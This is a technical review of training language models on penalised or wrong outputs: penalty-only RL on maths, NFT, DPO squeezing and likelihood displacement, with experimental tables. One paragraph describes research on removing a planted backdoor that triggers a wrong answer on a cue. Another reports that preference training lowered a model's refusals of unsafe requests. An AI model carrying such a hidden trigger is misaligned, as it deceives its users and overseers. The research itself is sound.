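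Abdolmaleki and colleagues came closer to using a fixed dataset in an experiment on stacking blocks with a simulated robot arm. They took 140,000 recorded attempts and labelled the actions in the first 40,000. They used a loss for imitating all 140,000 attempts as the anchor, in place of the KL term.

| Losses used | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Approved actions | 27 |
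| Approved actions and imitation | 26 |
| Disapproved actions and imitation | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Here the disapproved actions were far more useful than the approved ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong. The recordings came from a robot that was still learning, so the 100,000 unlabelled attempts probably contained much of the skilled behaviour. Imitating those attempts taught that behaviour, and the penalties removed the early mistakes that had been making it worse.

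### What the anchor has to cover

An anchor can specify what a model should write only for the prompts it covers. Yao and colleagues' KL term covers ordinary questions, so it doesn't specify how the model should reply to harmful ones. D²O and PMPO apply their anchors to the same prompts as their penalties, and models trained with these methods produce real answers in place of the disapproved ones.

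Newer work still combines approved and disapproved outputs. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) includes gradient ascent as a comparison method for a model with a planted fault, which makes it give a particular wrong answer when the prompt contains a cue. The method penalizes 500 of these wrong answers and anchors the model with an ordinary prediction loss, given a weight of 5, on matching multiple-choice questions with clean answers. The clean examples are effectively approved outputs, though not called that, and were chosen to resemble the disapproved ones as closely as possible.

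Covering the right prompts isn't enough if the reference model has no good answers to them. The PMPO derivation shows this in the extreme case where every output for a prompt is disapproved. Then d is 1, and the average over disapproved outputs equals the average over all reference outputs. With the KL weight at 1/d, which is also 1, the penalty and the anchor cancel, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A larger weight keeps the model close to the reference model's bad answers, and a smaller one leaves the penalty without a lower bound. Alpaca without moral instructions was probably close to this case on many harmful prompts. The developer then has to add guidance from elsewhere, which can be as little as Duan and colleagues' eleven instructions or Yao and colleagues' one-sentence refusal.

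## Reinforcement learning that penalizes only wrong answers

In the alignment experiments, a model trained on disapproved outputs needed an anchor that carried some information about good ones. Zhu and colleagues found an apparent exception in mathematics. They penalized models for their own wrong answers, with no reward for right ones and no KL penalty, and the models improved nearly as much as under standard reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since tried this with mixed results. Penalties alone seem to work when the model already gets a fair share of the training questions right, and to fail when it almost never does.

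### Automatic checkers and pass@k

The training data are questions with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each question, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Solutions with right answers are approved, and those with wrong or unreadable answers are disapproved. The trainer updates the model and then samples new solutions from it, so the data stay close to on-policy.

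Researchers often measure the result with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is right. Sampling exactly k solutions gives a noisy estimate. Zhu and colleagues therefore sample a larger number n, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the final score is the average over all problems. If 2 of 8 solutions are right, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

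Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. At k = 8, the first model still scores 50 percent, but the second scores 99.6 percent.

### The reward part and the penalty part

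With a reward r of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the loss for a question x is

L = −Σ_y r(x, y) π(y|x)

Zhu and colleagues split this sum in two:

L_reward = −(total probability of the right answers)

L_penalty = total probability of the wrong answers

Reward-only training drops the wrong answers from each batch, and penalty-only training drops the right ones.

Every answer is either right or wrong, so the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer add up to 1, and L_penalty equals 1 + L_reward. The exact gradients of L_reward and L_penalty are therefore identical, and giving one of them a larger weight changes the size of the average update but not its direction.

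In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, suppose that A and B are wrong and that C, which has a probability of 0.10, is right.

| Average change in score per sample (η = 1) | A (0.60, wrong) | B (0.30, wrong) | C (0.10, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From penalties when the model produces A | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| From penalties when the model produces B | +0.18 | −0.21 | +0.03 |
| Penalty-only total | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
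| Reward-only total | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |

When the trainer penalized only A, the probability A lost over three penalties went to B, and C's probability barely changed. Here the trainer also penalizes B whenever the model produces it, so B loses the probability it gains from A, and the probability of C, the right answer, rises without any reward.

Real training runs depart from this average. The model writes only a few solutions per question, so a single update can be far from the average. Trainers also make several updates from each batch, and the later ones are slightly off-policy.

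Many losses, including the one used by Zhu and colleagues, also divide each answer's contribution to the gradient by its length T. Reward-only training then maximizes the average of a score that is 1/T for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which the model can raise by making right answers shorter. Penalty-only training minimizes the average of a score that is 1/T for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, which the model can lower by making wrong answers longer.

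### Results at low and high k

Zhu and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. One, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specializes in mathematics. The other, Qwen3-4B, can produce a long passage of "thinking" before it answers, but they trained it with this feature turned off.

The experiments compared reward-only and penalty-only training with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use both right and wrong answers. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and raises or lowers each token's probability depending on how the result compares with the prediction. GRPO compares each solution with the others for the same question. The PPO and GRPO runs had a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. The reward-only and penalty-only runs had none because they worked better without it. All four had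 a very small bonus for varied output.

The table gives pass@k percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, computed from 256 solutions per problem. The last row shows a variant that keeps both parts and multiplies the reward part by 0.1.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 43.3 |
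| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Reward-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalty-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| Both, reward part × 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

On MATH, penalty-only training raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, compared with 13.4 for PPO. It matched the original model's score at pass@256, while every other method scored lower than the original. Reward-only training did well at pass@1 but fell below the original model by pass@4 and was almost 6 points below it at pass@256, so the original model could solve some problems in 256 attempts that the trained model couldn't.

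The same pattern held on a third test, AMC23. The reward-only model had the best pass@1, at 62.6 percent, and the worst pass@256, at 92.5 percent. The penalty-only model scored 60.9 percent on pass@1 and 100 percent on pass@256.

The AIME figures at k = 256 are less reliable than they look because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is two problems. The MATH results are better evidence. On MATH, penalty-only training matches the untrained model at k = 128 and 256 but does not beat it.

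The Qwen3-4B experiments tested whether training could bring out a skill the model already had. In thinking mode, the model's pass@k on MATH was 94.5 percent at k = 1 and 97.8 percent at k = 64. Without thinking mode, it scored 94.0 and 98.0 percent after penalty-only training, and 93.9 and 98.2 percent after GRPO. Reward-only training didn't improve the model and significantly lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

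### Why penalties leave other right answers alone

Suppose a model can reach the right answer by two routes, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and otherwise gives one wrong answer. A single update of each kind has these effects:

| Update (η = 1) | Route 1 | Route 2 | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Reward for route 1 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Penalty for the wrong answer | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

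Rewarding a correct answer takes probability from every other answer, including other correct ones. Penalizing a wrong answer takes probability only from that answer and shares it among the rest roughly in proportion to the probability they already had. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why penalties preserve more diversity than rewards, and their measurements are consistent with it. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how varied it is, stayed close to the original model's under penalties and dropped quickly under rewards.

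The equal averages in the previous table complicate this explanation. Route 2 loses probability when the model produces route 1 but gains when the model produces route 2, and over many samples the two methods change its probability in the same direction. But with only eight attempts at a question that has countless possible solutions, the model may never produce most of the right ones. Rewards then probably make the model keep producing whichever right solutions came up first, since each reward makes them more likely to come up again.

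Zhu and colleagues point out two other protections. The push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a penalty barely affects tokens that the model is nearly certain of, such as the ordinary grammar in a wrong solution. An entropy bonus is cruder because it pushes down confident tokens whether or not they are correct. Penalties also stop once the model no longer gives wrong answers.

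Gradient ascent in unlearning had no such stopping point because it kept penalizing the same fixed text. Zhu and colleagues' loss also clips each update, so once a token's probability has fallen by 20 percent since the model produced it, the penalty on that token has no gradient until the next batch.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested more directly whether it matters how probable the errors are. They strengthened or weakened the penalties on the 20 percent most probable tokens in wrong answers. Stronger penalties on these tokens kept the output more varied, while stronger penalties on the least probable tokens made it less varied.

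These protections don't last indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues saw a noticeable decline after hundreds of penalty-only updates. The variant that also gave right answers a small reward didn't have this problem, so the reward seems to keep training stable.

### How much weight right answers need

The variant with a small reward part is called Weighted-REINFORCE, and its loss is

λ × L_reward + L_penalty, with λ = 0.1

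If the model gets three quarters of its attempts right, the effective ratio of approved to disapproved weight is 3 × 0.1, or 0.3, and it reaches 1 only at about 91 percent accuracy. KTO's rule is to keep the ratio at 1 or higher, and a ratio of 0.5 badly damaged a KTO model's reasoning scores. The difference probably comes from the source of the data. The weight doesn't change the average direction of the update when the model produces all the answers itself, but it can reverse the direction for some outputs in a fixed collection of other people's labels.

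GRPO, by contrast, follows the lower end of KTO's rule automatically. If a share p of the answers to a question are right, GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives

each right answer: +√((1 − p)/p)

each wrong answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

With 2 right answers out of 8, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Both groups total 3.46 in absolute value, so the effective ratio is exactly 1, as it is for every question with at least one answer of each kind.

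Tang and colleagues varied the ratio between the weights on right and wrong answers when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. They multiplied one weight by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and left the other unchanged. Training depended mainly on the ratio, and validation results were best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. More weight on right answers made the training score rise faster but left the output shorter and less varied. Very heavy penalties on wrong answers slowed learning.

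### Mathematics and logic side by side

Both of Zhu and colleagues' models were already good at mathematics. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether penalties alone also work when the model lacks the skill. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps, either on mathematics problems or on SynLogic, a set of artificial logic puzzles. The two KOR-Bench tests also measure logical reasoning, with questions that need little outside knowledge. "Both" in the table means DAPO with right and wrong answers.

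| Model and test | Before | Both | Penalty-only | Reward-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| **Logic** | | | | |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
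| Llama, KOR-Bench logic | 28.8 | 34.4 | 28.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench ciphers | 4.8 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama, KOR-Bench ciphers | 8.4 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

On MATH500, penalties alone gave Qwen 92 percent of the full improvement. On the puzzles, penalties alone improved neither model, although rewards alone helped both a lot. The puzzles were learnable, since DAPO raised Qwen's score from 1.5 to 42.6 percent. Penalties again slowed the fall in entropy, but more varied answers don't help much when nearly all of them are wrong.

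Wu and colleagues conclude that penalty-only training works when the model is already strong on the task, which they measure with pass@k. The Llama results don't fit this conclusion well. They class Llama as weak in mathematics, yet training with penalties alone gave it 72 percent of the full gain on MATH500, slightly more than training with rewards alone.

Starting accuracy on the training questions may explain the results better than skill on each test. Llama solved about a third of MATH500 before training but less than 1 percent of SynLogic. Early in puzzle training, Wu and colleagues often drew two batches in a row without finding one puzzle that had both right and wrong answers. The KOR-Bench scores come from the same puzzle-trained models, so Llama's 28.8 percent on that logic test wouldn't have helped it during training.

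### Right and wrong answers in long-reasoning models

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two models that already write long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek had fine-tuned both models, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The training used about 40,000 mathematics questions, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. In the table, "other tests" is the average of four tests outside the training domain, and "noisy prompts" is the average of four mathematics scores after the researchers added two kinds of distracting text to the prompts.

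| Model and measure | Before | Both | Penalty-only | Reward-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 28.8 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5B, training questions | 54.5 | 60.7 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| 1.5B, other tests | 41.3 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| 1.5B, noisy prompts | 38.5 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 54.9 | 49.2 |
| 7B, training questions | 70.4 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 68.8 |
| 7B, other tests | 59.8 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
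| 7B, noisy prompts | 42.6 | 44.4 | 45.6 | 42.7 |

Mu and colleagues conclude that right answers mainly help a model fit its training data, while wrong answers help it generalize and cope with noise. The result for noise is the most consistent, because the penalty-only model had the best score in all eight comparisons. The evidence for generalization is weaker. With the smaller model, penalty-only training led training on both kinds of answer mostly because of one test, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 54.4 against 49.8. With the larger model, it had no lead.

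The larger model's scores also suggest that much of its training taught it to finish answers within the token limit rather than to do better mathematics. Training hardly changed its AIME score when it could write up to 32,768 tokens. With the 8,192-token limit used in training, the score rose from 39.3 to 51.0 percent after penalty-only training and to 51.7 percent after training on both right and wrong answers. Penalties can teach a model to finish in time because an unfinished answer counts as wrong.

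In a longer experiment, Mu and colleagues trained the smaller model in three stages, raising the length limit each time. Training only on wrong answers in all three stages gave an average of 49.0 over ten scores, compared with 47.5 for training on both right and wrong answers. The best result, 49.6, came from using only wrong answers in the first two stages and both kinds in the last. Zhu and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, using penalties as a warm-up before ordinary training.

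Tang and colleagues got a very different result with the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Training on only one kind of answer damaged its reasoning, and the damage grew as training went on. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalties alone helped, but less than training on both kinds of answer, and pass@32 only matched DAPO's. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steady progress, and the model eventually wrote garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties moved probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became likely enough to appear.

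A difference in method may explain part of the conflict. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's weights from all the answers to a question, then removed the right ones. That formula gives every answer a weight of zero when all of them are wrong, so they penalized errors only on questions that the model sometimes solved. In Zhu and colleagues' version, which Tang and colleagues say they followed, every wrong answer gets −1, even when all the answers to a question are wrong. Penalties on such questions can change the model without making a right answer noticeably more likely.

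Training on right answers alone can also fail. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) reports that a model with 0.5 billion parameters collapsed within 20 steps of reward-only GRPO, with its reward and answer length both falling sharply. RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own best answers, had the same result. Models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters didn't collapse, but their answers became shorter and their rewards stopped improving. When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on right answers alone, it also learned to guess answers without reasoning, although its reward later recovered.

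### Plausible wrong answers

The experiments described so far treat a careless formatting mistake and a subtle error in a proof as equally wrong. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model learns more from convincing errors, because it quickly learns to avoid obvious ones.

They trained a separate model to produce convincing errors. Its reward was highest for a well-formatted solution with coherent reasoning and a wrong final answer. A right answer got a small reward at most, and a badly formatted solution got −1. They then trained the target model with DPO, pairing its own right solutions with these wrong ones. Because this training used pairs, it is evidence about which errors are useful, not about penalty-only training.

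All three target models had already been trained with GRPO. The table gives the average of seven test scores, recalculated from the individual results because the published averages divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Target model | After GRPO | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
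| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on plausible errors did better than training on ordinary ones every time, by 0.9 to 5.0 points. But it improved on the GRPO model by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which could be chance. The 2.03 percent improvement in the abstract doesn't match the table.

A separate experiment better isolates the effect of plausibility. Di and colleagues removed the part of the reward that measured how convincing the reasoning was. Trained with the resulting wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 32.3 percent on five mathematics tests, compared with 34.5 for the full method and 33.3 before training. When they instead stopped requiring the final answer to be wrong, the average fell to 27.0, so penalizing correct solutions did far more harm than penalizing less convincing wrong ones.

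### NFT turns wrong answers into a supervised signal

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, approach wrong answers as a problem of fitting a probability distribution. NFT stands for Negative-aware Fine-Tuning. Its starting point is that a model's answers to a question are a mixture of its right answers and its wrong ones. If a share p of the answers are right, then

p × π⁺(y|x) + (1 − p) × π⁻(y|x) = π_old(y|x)

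Here π_old is the model that wrote the answers, π⁺ is its distribution over answers given that they are right, and π⁻ is its distribution given that they are wrong. The trainer wants the model to become π⁺. Since π_old is known and the checker's results give an estimate of p, anything the trainer learns about π⁻ also determines π⁺.

NFT uses this identity to write the wrong-answer distribution in terms of the model in training, π_θ:

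π⁻_θ = (π_old − p × π_θ) / (1 − p)

This is the implicit negative policy. It isn't a second network, only a formula. The trainer fits it to the wrong answers by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and this changes π_θ. With R = π_θ/π_old, the loss on a wrong answer is

−log [ (1 − pR) / (1 − p) ]

Apart from a constant, this is the unlikelihood loss with pR in place of the unwanted token's probability. Its gradient with respect to log π_θ is pR/(1 − pR), which shrinks as the wrong answer becomes less likely. The loss also can't fall below log(1 − p), so NFT avoids the unbounded decrease in loss that makes gradient ascent dangerous.

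Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fitting wrong answers alone would produce exactly π⁺. In the two-route example, π⁺ gives the routes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the same ratio as before. PMPO's derivation also removed the disapproved outputs and kept the proportions of the rest.

In practice, NFT also fine-tunes on the right answers, applies the loss to each token separately, and skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. It caps the penalty so that the push against a wrong answer doesn't grow as that answer becomes more likely, because stronger penalties made the results worse. With a suitable weight for each question, its gradient equals GRPO's when the data are on-policy.

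The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. Rejection fine-tuning uses the same right answers as NFT and discards the wrong ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Chen and colleagues estimate that right answers account for about 80 percent of the larger model's total gain and wrong answers for the other 20 percent. This seems compatible with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose penalty-only model got 93 percent of PPO's gain on MATH at k = 1 and whose reward-only model got 81 percent. Those two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't both be separate contributions. Either kind of answer can produce most of the improvement alone, so whichever kind a researcher adds second will appear to matter little.

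### When penalties alone are enough

NFT's identity also suggests why the results differ so much. Every answer is right or wrong, so the average gradient of log π over all of a model's own answers is zero. If g_right and g_wrong are the averages for each kind, then

p × g_right + (1 − p) × g_wrong = 0

If p is the probability that the model answers correctly, rewarding one right answer moves the model, on average, in the same direction as penalizing one wrong answer, but (1 − p)/p times as far. Each answer of the rarer kind therefore moves the model further on average, which exactly offsets its rarity, so right and wrong answers contribute equally overall.

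The noise in each push doesn't shrink in the same way. If it is about the same size for every answer, the total noise grows with the square root of the number of answers.

| Share of answers that are right | Average effect of one reward, compared with one penalty | Noise in penalty-only training, compared with reward-only |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times | 7 times |
| 25% | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | equal | equal |
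| 75% | one third | 0.6 times |

A model that solves 2 percent of its puzzles learns no more from 98 wrong answers than from 2 right ones, and the signal from the wrong answers is seven times as noisy. Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiments were close to this case. When a model solves three quarters of its questions, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly did on MATH by the end of training, its wrong answers give the cleaner signal.

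*R³L* (2026) makes a related argument about training in which failures dominate. If the model is confident in its wrong answers and rarely produces the right one, penalties greatly reduce the probability of the wrong answers but raise that of each alternative only a little.

GRPO's weights make penalties even weaker on hard questions. At 2 percent accuracy, each wrong answer gets a weight of −0.14 and each right answer gets a weight of 7, so penalties supply about 2 percent of the average improvement. If Wu and colleagues kept this weighting when they dropped the right answers, as their description suggests, little useful signal remained.

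Penalties alone therefore seem to work only if the model already solves a fair share of its training questions and learns from its own current errors. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varies starting accuracy on the same set of questions. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Mu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model got about 70 percent of its training questions right from the start, and Tang and colleagues still damaged that model with penalties alone. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune one model on SynLogic to several levels of accuracy and then train each version only on its wrong answers.

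## Penalties on outputs the model rarely produces

In the mathematics experiments, models learned from their own wrong answers, which they were still fairly likely to give. But the current model may hardly ever produce the outputs that drew complaints about an older model, or samples stored from earlier in training. Penalising such an output can also make other outputs less likely, including good ones, while making the model's most likely output even more likely. Researchers limit this damage mainly by giving approved outputs slightly more total weight, or by weakening each penalty as the model stops producing the penalised output.

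### Where the probability goes

In the earlier softmax example, the trainer penalized A, the most likely of three outputs with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the trainer penalizes C instead, again with η = 1, C's score falls by 0.9, A's rises by 0.6 and B's rises by 0.3. B loses probability even though its score rises, because A's score rises twice as much and the probabilities must sum to one.

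| Treatment (η = 1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One penalty on C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Three penalties on C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| One penalty on B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

After three penalties on C, A's probability has risen by 0.29. Of that, 0.10 came from C and 0.19 came from B, even though B was not penalized.

A simple threshold determines which outputs gain. For a small step, an output's log-probability changes by the change in its own score minus the average change in all the scores, weighted by probability. When the trainer penalizes output k, another output j therefore gains probability only if

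p_j > Σ_i p_i² − p_k

The sum of squares here is 0.46. Penalizing C sets the threshold at 0.36, so A gains probability and B loses it. Penalizing A sets the threshold below zero, so B and C both gain.

Language models often give the top token a much higher probability than this. If the top token has a probability of 0.95 and the penalized token has 0.001, the threshold is about 0.90, so every token except the top one loses probability.

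Unlikelihood training reduces this effect because it pushes less on rare outputs, although B still loses a little probability. NPO doesn't reduce it at the start of training, because its weight begins at 1. If the model generates its own training data, rare outputs seldom appear, so the trainer seldom penalizes them.

### The squeezing effect in trained models

Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that, for a simple softmax classifier, penalizing an output always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. The remaining outputs tend to lose more probability when the model is already very confident and when the penalized output is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland call this shift of probability toward the most likely output the squeezing effect.

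DPO pairs each penalty with a push towards an approved output, but this does not fully prevent the problem. If both outputs were single tokens after the same prompt, with independent scores, the effects of the push and the penalty on every other token's score would cancel exactly. In longer answers, the effects cancel only until the first token that differs. After that, the penalty changes predictions in contexts that the approved answer never reaches.

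Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH collection or UltraFeedback. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on the pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of both answers, ChatGPT's rephrasings of them, answers to other questions and random strings of words.

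During DPO, none of the tracked responses became more likely. The dispreferred answers lost probability faster than their rephrasings, and rephrasings of the preferred answers lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the dispreferred ones. During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred answers kept gaining probability.

To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. The preferred answers had gained less, from −130 to −90, over eight passes of fine-tuning. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, or even one that the model would write. But the model did become much more confident in its top choices, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain why models trained this way repeat phrases.

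One remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and dispreferred answers before DPO. This makes the dispreferred answers likely enough that penalizing them does less harm to other outputs. Two AI judges compared the resulting models with models trained in the usual way.

| Passes of DPO | Wins for the new method, ChatGPT | Wins for the new method, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
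| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new method did slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect after training on bad answers, but better after DPO. The improvement is more certain than its size, because the judges disagree considerably about how large it is.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that process images as well as text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", dispreferred answers to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO's coefficient often doesn't shrink enough to stop the updates on these answers, partly because it depends on how far the two answers' probabilities have moved from those under the reference model. At the first step, the coefficient is one half for every pair, however unlikely the dispreferred answer is.

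### Approved outputs that fall with similar disapproved ones

Penalties can also reduce the probability of the approved output. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it by training on a single prompt with one-token answers, so it doesn't require long answers or conflicting examples.

Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the approved tokens, then trained each one with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the approved token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

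| Model | Approved / disapproved | Approved token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
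| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes".

This can't happen if every token has an independent score, because DPO would then lower only the disapproved token's score. In a real model, the scores depend on shared parameters. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, called the hidden embedding. Each token v has a vector W_v, called its unembedding, and its score is the dot product W_v · h. DPO moves h in the direction of W_approved − W_disapproved, which changes the score of every token whose unembedding isn't at right angles to that direction.

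A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how the opposite of an approved answer can become more likely. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" be (−2, 1) and "Yes" be (1, 1). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 0). A step of size 1 in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. If their probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become about 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never" than before, as the trainer wanted, but "Yes" has also become far more likely.

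For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − |h⁺|²

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings across the approved and disapproved answers, respectively. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm.

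Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test made up of such requests, fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Probability had moved from the approved refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding an ordinary prediction loss on the approved answers.

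Single labels probably don't remove this risk. If users disapprove of a refusal because it is rude, a penalty on it may make polite refusals less likely too. In Li and colleagues' unlikelihood training, the approved replies lost probability in a similar way.

### A baseline that balances rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, off-policy data usually come from an older copy of the model, because generating and checking new answers for every update is slow. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study how strong the penalties should be in this case. Their method, AsymRE, maximizes

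average over y from μ of (r(y) − V) × log π(y)

where μ is the model that wrote the answers, r is the reward and V is a number called the baseline. With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, each right answer has weight 1 − V and each wrong answer has weight V. A baseline of 0 gives supervised fine-tuning on right answers, and a baseline of 1 gives penalties alone.

The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update when the model writes its own training answers, but it does change the final model when the answers come from another policy, μ. Arnal and colleagues prove this for a softmax with an independent score for each output. The critical value of the baseline is V^μ, the average reward of the answers from μ.

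If V is below V^μ, the policy approaches

π*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (V^μ − V)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. As V rises, fewer outputs keep any probability. If V equals V^μ, only the outputs with the largest value of μ(y)(r(y) − V) survive, which usually means just one. If V is above V^μ, the result depends on the starting policy and is again usually a single output.

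For binary rewards, this threshold is the point where the effective ratio is 1. If a share s of the answers are right, the right answers have total weight s(1 − V) and the wrong answers have total weight (1 − s)V. These weights are equal when V = s, and s is also the value of V^μ. The theorem therefore gives a reason to keep the effective ratio above 1, as KTO's rule recommends, although KTO's loss has a different shape.

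Suppose that μ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and that B and C are both right.

| Baseline V | Effective ratio | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no penalties | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.67 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.56 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

C disappears once V reaches 0.25, even though it is a correct answer and every example of it is rewarded. A still appears in 60 percent of the fixed data after the policy has stopped producing it. Because of the squeezing effect, each further penalty on A raises the scores of B and C in proportion to their current probabilities, so B's lead over C keeps growing.

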